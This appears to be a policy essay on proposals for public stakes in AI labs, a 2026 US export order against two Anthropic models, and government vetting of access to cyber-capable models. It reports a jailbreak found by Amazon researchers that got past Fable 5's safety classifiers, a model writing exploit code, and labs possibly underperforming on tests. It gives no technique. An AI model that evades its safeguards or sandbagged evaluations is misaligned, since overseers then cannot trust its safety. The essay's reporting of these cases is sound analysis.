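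Sanders is right that the labs could not have trained their models without other people's writing. But his argument doesn't explain why the public's share should be half, or why it should extend to companies that build data centres and robots. People outside the United States wrote much of the text and would get nothing. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, calls the plan an unconstitutional expropriation. If courts agreed, the government would have to pay for the shares.

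Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker, of the progressive Roosevelt Institute, are more interested in voting rights than in dividends, and ask whether the public will get a meaningful say in how a handful of companies remake work and public debate. They point out that governments in Europe and Asia commonly hold shares in important companies, and credit public stakes in companies like Volkswagen and Renault with limiting offshoring. The designers of the equity tax in Sanders's bill, writing for the LPE Project, also want the public to be owners "with a voice" inside the companies.

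Ownership gives the public a say only if someone accountable votes the shares. Wilkins and Tucker themselves complain that public debate played little or no role in the Intel deal, and the government then promised to vote with Intel's management. Sanders's commission would improve on that, but voters would influence it only through the politicians who chose its members, which is also how they influence a regulator. The commission's advantage over a regulator is that it could object to a plan before the company carried it out, even if the plan broke no rule.

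Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors gave up on them. Schneier and Sanders think that could happen because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and compete with free alternatives that are only slightly worse. They would split each failed company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory supervised by Congress, and the computing side would run like a local water or electricity utility, with regulated charges. They point to public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as evidence that governments can do this.

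Schneier and Sanders's case for rescuing the labs is weaker if free models are nearly as good, because the public would lose less from the labs' collapse. They answer that the labs' staff and products are too valuable to lose. A reader of Schneier's blog replied that somebody would buy the pieces anyway. That is probably right, but the most likely buyers are the biggest technology companies, so a public purchase could at least keep the industry from becoming more concentrated. The government would also struggle to keep the researchers it was paying for, because Schneier and Sanders propose bringing the highest salaries into line with the civil service.

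Ackerman would act before a failure. His October 2026 essay begins with a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He presents this as permission to harm up to 50 people, but the threshold only determines when regulators could block a model and doesn't make smaller harms legal. Legislators who found it too high could lower it.

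After readers took the essay for a bailout proposal, Ackerman clarified that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over their companies. He had been more cautious a year earlier in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, conceding that the Act might not allow outright nationalisation. He suggested that Congress restore the Act's lapsed power to requisition property, or that the government wait until the companies needed a rescue and then impose contract terms just short of confiscation. He also considered adding justices to the Supreme Court. His plan therefore needs a friendly Congress and probably a different Court, and a movement with that much power could choose less drastic ways to control AI.

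### Favouritism and conflicts of interest

Officials who choose companies to invest in can favour their friends. Harder reports that Tim Pawlenty, a former Republican governor who now leads the solar industry's trade association, said government is "not well suited to pick winners and losers". The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicts that Sanders's bill would politicise the whole technology industry and deter innovation.

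The charge of favouritism applies more to Trump's deals than to the bill, because a tax on every company above a certain size leaves officials little choice about whom to include. But the bill could weaken competition, since a fund that owned half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would gain if they stopped undercutting each other's prices. The commission would have a duty to promote fair competition, but also to keep the fund solvent.

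Ownership also gives the government a financial reason to regulate gently. If a safety rule cut the value of AI companies by 10 per cent, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion and the yearly payment to each American would fall by about $100. A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would lose only about $4 billion. The government already shares in all companies' profits through corporation tax, but a shareholding gives it a reason to protect particular companies.

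Volkswagen shows how government shareholding can go wrong. In 2015 the premier of Lower Saxony, who sat on the company's supervisory board, let Volkswagen see a speech about its emissions scandal before he delivered it in the state parliament. He said he had only wanted the facts checked.

Kalash would keep any shares in a fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, and would rule out any exemption from competition or liability law. These measures have few drawbacks and would reduce the conflict of interest, but would not remove it, because the same politicians would still answer to voters for both the fund's payments and the safety rules.

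### Bailouts and the price of a lab

Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if taxpayers rescue the AI industry, they should own it afterwards. Critics of the administration fear a rescue in which the public pays and gets little control. Fortune (2026) called a stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". That description is accurate if the government buys new shares, because the company gets the money. It applies less well to OpenAI's reported offer to give shares away or to Sanders's tax, neither of which gives the companies cash. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but once millions of people depended on its payments, a later Congress would find it hard to let a large AI company fail.

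The 2009 rescue of General Motors is a useful precedent. The American government put about $50 billion into the carmaker and took about 61 per cent of it. By the end of 2013 the government had sold all its shares, at a loss of more than $10 billion. The company survived, so the loss may have been worth it. But General Motors had factories and a fairly stable product, while a failed lab would need enormous new spending on computers every year to keep up.

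Buying a healthy lab would cost far more. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. By 4 December the shares were about 45 per cent above the offer price, implying a value of around $2.2 trillion. The $30 billion in the federal tracker would buy less than 1.5 per cent of the company. Half would cost $1.1 trillion at the market price, and shareholders usually demand more than that in a takeover. The government would get a valuable asset, provided the researchers stayed.

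The listing also makes the scenario that Schneier and Sanders described look more distant, since investors have so far backed Anthropic rather than rejected it. Ackerman would avoid the cost of nationalisation by refusing to pay compensation. France, which he mentions as a warning, found that hard. Before it nationalised five industrial groups and dozens of banks in 1982, its Constitutional Council made the government raise the compensation. A new government began selling the companies four years later.

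A golden share would cost the Treasury almost nothing, which makes it much cheaper than a buyout for a government that mainly wants control over releases. The government would still need to offer something in return, as it did when it approved the sale of U.S. Steel, and investors would probably pay less for shares in a lab whose launches officials could veto.

### Would public ownership widen access?

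Schneier and Sanders expect a public lab to make the most important models open and transparent. A state owner wouldn't need to make a profit, so it could offer a model at cost to schools and small businesses, or publish the weights. But it could equally keep the best model for its own armed forces and spies.

Because the American government owned the satellite navigation system GPS, it could restrict accurate positioning for years and then offer it to the whole world. It built GPS for the military, then let civilians use it free of charge, but deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000.

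Sanders's bill could restrict access to models or widen it. His commission would have to promote public safety, which might lead it to hold back a model that finds software flaws, and Sanders wants Americans to be able to slow AI down. The yearly payments, however, would push the commission towards selling every model as widely as possible. A passive shareholder would have the same financial interest in wide sales but no vote to act on it.

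A government that wants wider access can bargain for it without owning shares. Kalash suggests that companies which benefit from public computing power, energy or research grants should give something in return, such as cheap computing for universities or AI tools for hospitals. A government can also restrict access without owning shares, as the limited launch of GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

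## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department restricted both models under export law in a private letter to the company. The order targeted foreigners, but Americans also lost access to the models.

### How export law applies to a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules. Most of them work through a public list, which exporters use to check whether they need a licence for a given item, destination and buyer.

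Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a company exports technology or source code when it releases them to a foreign person, even if that person is in the United States. This is called a deemed export, because the law treats it as a shipment to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, a chip maker in Texas that shows controlled blueprints to an Indian engineer on a work visa has exported them to India. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign. The rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs.

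BIS can bypass the public list by sending an is-informed letter, which tells one company it now needs a licence for particular exports. The letter takes effect at once, and BIS doesn't have to publish it or invite comments. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often as a first step towards a public rule. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received them as recently as 2025.

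Before June 2026, export controls on AI applied almost entirely to chips. The exception was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, in which the outgoing Biden administration put the weights of advanced closed models on the control list. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, whereas Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) also describes the entry for weights as unenforced. Either way, the government was not applying any general control on exporting model weights when it restricted access to Anthropic's models.

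Customers who use a model through an API don't receive its weights, and BIS had long advised companies that transactions of this kind were generally not exports. In an opinion on cloud computing, BIS (2009) reasoned that a company renting out computing power ships no goods, software or technology to the user, so it need not ask about the user's nationality. The company still couldn't knowingly help with certain missile, chemical or biological weapons projects. According to Burns (2013), a 2011 opinion was similarly lenient about a cloud provider's foreign technical staff. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) then applied the 2009 reasoning to programs that foreign customers run on American servers. It found no export of software, but possibly one of technology.

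Many members of Congress also thought the law did not cover remote use, and wanted it to. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not passed the bill when the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic.

### From release to shutdown

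Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would probably still not reach anything dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive work.

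Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors and cloud suppliers, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their findings reached the administration through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Reddie.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that followed. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", with criminal and civil penalties if it didn't. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could apply for licences but had little hope of getting them, because BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, one of the rules Lutnick relied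 on, sets a presumption of denial. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening.

The shutdown unsettled allied governments and set off two weeks of negotiation. Anthropic technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. More than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether unrestricted models had the same abilities and who would decide when to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

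Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. It allowed organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5* cites a Reuters report that the exemption covered more than 100 companies and institutions. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it.

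On 30 June the department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and Anthropic redirected these to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also agreed to give officials early access to new models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would tell the government about serious jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, as the company had been working with government testers for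 nearly two years. Even so, the government came out of a dispute about one bypass with a promise of early access to future models, without a shareholding or a new law.

Mythos 5 remained restricted. At the end of June, only a set of approved American organisations had regained access, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over the other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. Anthropic wrote that the export controls on both models had ended, but S&P Global (2026) described the government's action in mid-July as a partial reversal. If Anthropic was right, the remaining limits on Mythos 5 rested on an understanding between the company and the government rather than on the earlier licence requirement.

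### The dispute over the bypass

Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia would get hold of the models and use them, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be accurate, because "unacceptable risk" is the regulation's own wording and the letter apparently added no supporting facts.

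David Sacks gave a fuller version in public, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Anthropic's refusal left the government with no better option.

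Anthropic described a much less serious problem. In its first statement, it said that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known software flaws. After two weeks of tests, it reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also disclosed something its first statement had not mentioned, that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

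The result for Kimi K2.7 is the best evidence against the order. If a Chinese model could do everything in Amazon's report, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese military intelligence withheld no ability that the report had demonstrated. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they covered only the flaws in the report. Officials could reasonably worry that one of the model's many users would find a variation on the technique that unlocked more of its abilities. Anthropic answered that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. That made a quick repair with close monitoring look safer than officials feared, though it couldn't rule out that someone would find a worse flaw later.

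The bypass is an even weaker reason for restricting Mythos 5. Its vetted users already had access to the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block, so they did not need a jailbreak.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global reports that he wouldn't confirm or deny Jassy's role. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI could have believed that and still worried about a particular gap, but the government has not publicly explained how it got from the test results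 to a worldwide order.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. The administration told Axios that the company had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and objected that the process was neither transparent nor based on technical facts, but it did not object to government vetoes in general. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that, two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models.

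Outsiders can check only part of this. Bloomberg published the letter of 12 June four days after Anthropic received it, and journalists have quoted the letter of 26 June. Amazon's report and the government's evaluation would show how dangerous the bypass was and what officials knew about it, but neither appears to be public.

### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries. Section 4817(b)(1) of the United States Code, part of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

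Whether these were enough depends on what the government was controlling. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter was public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible and distinguished between the model's weights, its outputs and access to it.

The government's case is strongest for the model weights, because they are the technology itself. If a foreign employee of Anthropic can access them, the deemed-export rule probably applies. But the weights stay on servers in the United States when customers use the model, so this argument doesn't justify cutting off customers. Applying the rule to employees could also have locked out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

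Some outputs might count as controlled technology too. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and a model's instructions for building a controlled hacking tool could fit that definition. Most answers plainly don't fit it, such as when a foreign lawyer asks Fable 5 to shorten a contract and receives nothing of military value. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter restricted the models as a whole and identified no controlled items that their outputs would help develop.

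The government therefore had to treat access as an export to cut off every foreign customer. The case for doing so, as Loveless sets it out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. The government could also point to distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, access resembles a slow release of the technology.

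Harvard Law Review answers the distillation argument with the example of object code. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

The bureau's own advice is harder for the government to answer. For 17 years companies had relied on the view that selling a service on an American server was generally not an export. An agency may change its position, but a court would expect it to explain why, and merely citing legal authority would be a weak explanation. The House vote on remote access also counts against the government, but it is weaker evidence because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

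The order's geographical scope is another problem. Section 744.22 names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and also covers the few countries under the tightest American restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. Lutnick's order applied to every foreign person, including Canadians. The government could reply that the rule covers diversion, and that a Chinese agency could use the model through someone in Toronto. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave some factual basis for fearing their use by foreign military intelligence, but considers it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person on these grounds. Officials could have made a much stronger case for blocking the named countries and customers who appeared to be acting for them.

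Section 4817 fits the form of the order better. In the text that LegalFix reproduces, it mentions interim controls imposed by "informing a person that a license is required". But it applies to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process. Kessler testified that the letter had no interagency review and didn't need one. He may be right about is-informed letters in general, but that doesn't show that the government had properly identified these models as an emerging technology. The four members of Congress asked about this step. If the government skipped it, section 4817 would give the order little support.

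Just Security also asked why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, when the Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models, and that Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. An is-informed letter always singles someone out, so unequal treatment doesn't make it unlawful, but it could help Anthropic argue that the order was retaliation. The company successfully argued this in California about the measures that followed its dispute with the Pentagon. A published control on every model above a stated technical threshold would have avoided much of this suspicion, and Mayer Brown points out that BIS already has a temporary category it could use for this.

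Anthropic never took these arguments to court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, employs Canadian developers in Canada. It sued on 23 June, calling the loss of Fable 5 "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion argued that no existing export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies, so a company in Legion's position generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which left little for a court to undo, and there appears to have been no ruling on the merits.

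The order was probably lawful in keeping the weights from foreign employees, but probably unlawful in banning ordinary foreign customers. No court has ruled on either question, so officials can still threaten to send another letter. Kessler told the committee that labs now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. A lab deciding whether to volunteer a model for review has to consider that threat.

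### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It had never needed one, because under the 2009 opinion cloud providers didn't have to ask users their nationality, and a chatbot company has little other reason to check it.

A customer's internet address gives a rough location, which is easy to disguise, and does not show citizenship. A payment card shows where the bank is. The order treated an Indian student in Boston as a foreign person, but not an Indian citizen living there with permanent residence. Taken literally, the words "any destination worldwide" would also have stopped an American from using the model on a trip to Paris, so Anthropic would have had to check each user's location as well as their legal status.

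Controls are harder still to apply to business customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that they would have to cover API calls, tools with a model built in, and agents that send requests without a person typing them.

| Who uses the model | What someone would have to check |
|---|---|
| An individual subscriber | Identity, location, and proof of citizenship, permanent residence or protected refugee status |
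| An employee of an American company | The same for each employee, because an American employer can have foreign staff |
| A customer of another company's app | The same for a person who may have no account with Anthropic, so the app's maker would have to do it |
| An automated agent | Who set the task and who can see the results |

Banks verify their customers' identities, so a lab could build a similar system given enough time. But citizenship is harder to prove than identity. Ordinary American driving licences don't prove citizenship, and about half of Americans have no passport. Even if a lab with 200 million users classified 99.9 per cent of them correctly, it would get 200,000 wrong. It would lock out some Americans and admit some foreigners whose every request might break the law.

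A government could make compliance easier by setting a notice period and defining what counts as a reasonable check. For example, it could accept location data and a signed declaration for ordinary use, and require documents only for advanced cyber features. Even a strict system would exclude honest foreigners more reliably than spies, since an intelligence service can borrow an American's account or pay someone to open one.

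The exemption of 26 June avoided the problem by letting staff at approved organisations use Mythos 5 regardless of nationality. Americans at unlisted organisations could not use it. Anthropic had to recognise only about a hundred organisations, which could manage their own staff, instead of checking the citizenship of everyone who used its app.

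## How approved-user lists work

In June 2026, the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return to a list of approved organisations. AI companies had kept such lists since the spring, and the government's system builds on theirs. A model can now pass through five stages before the public gets it: a capability test, designation as a covered frontier model, a period of government access, release to trusted partners, and wider release. The main justification for the wait is that it gives defenders time to repair their software.

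### The companies' own programmes

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving a dozen large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations access to Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos. Anthropic chose the recipients itself. It expected other developers, including some who might not be careful with them, to build similar models before long, and it wanted defenders to find the flaws in important software first.

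The partners suited that purpose because a fix to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The programme later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

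OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

A lab that picks its own partners can favour its best customers. An organisation it turns away has nowhere to appeal, but can still apply to a competing lab. If the government approves every lab's list, an organisation that officials distrust may be shut out of all the best models.

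The government was involved in Glasswing before the export order. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced on 9 June that Mythos 5 would go to Glasswing partners "in collaboration with the US government". President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 a week earlier.

### Testing and designation

The executive order gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Under the White House's text of the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model crosses it. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the federal agency for civilian cyber defence. Developers may ask for a decision while still working on a model. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that was dangerous in biology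 but poor at hacking would not qualify.

Civilian officials had led this work until then. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The NSA knows more about real cyberattacks than almost anyone, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own reasons to want early use of a model that finds security flaws.

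Because the tests are secret, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will cross the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that nobody outside government can comment on the criteria, though companies can usually comment when an agency sets a standard. But secrecy also prevents labs from training a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on the test questions. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or general capability, so that developers know when to expect a review.

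A fixed threshold would also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the best models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026. If officials had set the threshold at 50 per cent, they would soon have been reviewing nearly every new frontier model. They also have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a test without safeguards would put them on the same side of the threshold.

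### The 30-day window

Once a model counts as covered, the order lets the developer give the government access to it "for a period of up to 30 days" before giving it to "other trusted partners". Some press reports instead describe the period as ending with public release. CBS News described previews before models "are released to the public", and Fortune wrote of early access before "broader release".

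The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have a model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than they do. Suppose a lab finishes a model on 1 March and the government uses the full 30 days. The partners then get the model on 31 March. If they have it to themselves for 60 days, the public gets it on 30 May, 90 days after the lab finished it.

Officials can test the model themselves during the window instead of relying on the developer's word. Ropes & Gray worries about trade secrets. The order mentions protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, but each developer would have to negotiate the details. The preview also delays release. If a lab's lead over its competitors lasts seven months, a 30-day delay uses up about a seventh of it.

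Participation is voluntary on paper, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Just Security argued that the president couldn't have created a licensing system this way, because the order invokes no statute that would allow one. But the disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models. Another section leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one such power against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

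### Choosing the trusted partners

Under the order, developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". The stated aims are secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure. The order sets no criteria for membership, and it isn't clear who decides if the developer and the government disagree. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a rejected company couldn't sue under it. The order does require CISA to help small operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

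Officials were approving users before the framework existed. According to Quartz, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, and initially limited access to all three. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest, went to about 20 partners and that the government had approved each one. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report that Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". If that is accurate, OpenAI was seeking approval for its choices, not just notifying officials of them.

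Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open one. The company also said that this kind of vetting should not become the long-term default. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. The restricted period lasted 12 days. The public still doesn't know why those partners qualified, or what officials learned during that time that made a wider release acceptable.

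In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. The same week, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the Glasswing and Daybreak lists would now need explicit government approval. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that one of them said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of which companies got new models. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. CNBC's report was about approving customers, and the official denied approving releases, so both statements could be literally true.

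Gold Eagle appears to be the clearinghouse that the executive order told the Treasury to set up. The order has it coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and decide which patches are most urgent, but does not have it choose a lab's customers. A body that knows which important systems have unrepaired flaws could give good advice on who needs a model, but if CNBC's source is right, Gold Eagle has much more power than the order describes.

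The Center for American Progress describes how officials could abuse a secret list. They could give one political party's national committee early access before an election and refuse the other. They could also hold back one company's model while a competitor in which the president's family had invested went ahead. Both cases are hypothetical, but outsiders would have trouble detecting either one while both the criteria and the names are secret. Publishing every name might help attackers choose targets, but publishing the criteria would carry much less risk.

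### The unpublished framework

The administration met the order's 1 August deadline for the framework but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that there were no plans to publish it. Companies that weren't invited didn't know what it contained. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners.

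*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that some open models would not need vetting. The exemption matters little if such models are too weak to cross the threshold. Exempting a model that did cross it would be strange, because a developer can't recall published weights, so officials would have to find any problem before release.

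By September the secrecy had become a political issue. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wanted the framework published. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported confusion over the trusted-partner programme and suggested that membership might be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. In mid-October Conner was still asking which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped labs from sharing models with foreign governments. No public version seems to have appeared by the start of December.

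There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but they don't extend to the membership rules. A hospital that wants to apply needs to know that it must, for example, train its staff and keep records of how they use a model, and an attacker gains very little from learning this.

### How the autumn models came out

Releases since September have been much less restrictive than the June launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first "critical" model for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), this means it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Even so, OpenAI planned to offer it to ordinary subscribers within days of giving it to Daybreak organisations, and reserved only the strongest cyber features for a small group of testers.

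| Model and launch date | First users | Wider release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | About 20 partners approved by the government | Official "green light" reported on 8 July |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Daybreak organisations | Planned within days, without the strongest cyber features |
| Fable 5.2, 9 November | All users | Same day |
| Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Approved applicants in cybersecurity and biomedical research | None |
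| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | Subscribers and API customers | Same day |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos again share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations that need the model without them can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's verification programmes. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October Anthropic had merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals, creating three tiers of access. Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models reached subscribers and API customers at the same time.

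By November, the labs were mostly restricting particular versions and features of a model instead of delaying the whole model's public release. This is better for most customers, because someone who wants help with a spreadsheet doesn't need a hacking tool and doesn't have to wait while officials vet the people who do.

The government's part in the November releases is unclear. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the company's own tests of whether the models reach the critical level, but an NSA designation could be secret. A 30-day preview could also have happened beforehand without customers noticing. CNBC reported in July that officials were approving the organisations that get Mythos, but it is unclear whether they still do. The formal position at the start of December appears unchanged since August, with the order in force and the framework finished, voluntary and unpublished.

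### Do defenders gain enough time?

A head start protects a piece of software if its defenders finish before an attacker with an equally good model can use the flaw:

time to find, check, patch and install < head start + time an attacker needs to find and exploit the flaw

Suppose defenders take 10 days to find a flaw, 20 to confirm it, 14 to write the patch and 60 to get most users to install it, for a total of 104 days. If attackers are seven months behind, the defenders finish with more than three months to spare. But if the report first sits in a queue for six months, the total rises to about 284 days, and attackers find the flaw before most users have installed the patch.

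Publishing a patch can show attackers where the flaw is, and they then need little time to exploit it. Axios reported that Mythos wrote an exploit for an already public Windows flaw in 31 minutes. Slow installation is therefore dangerous even after the developer has done everything right.

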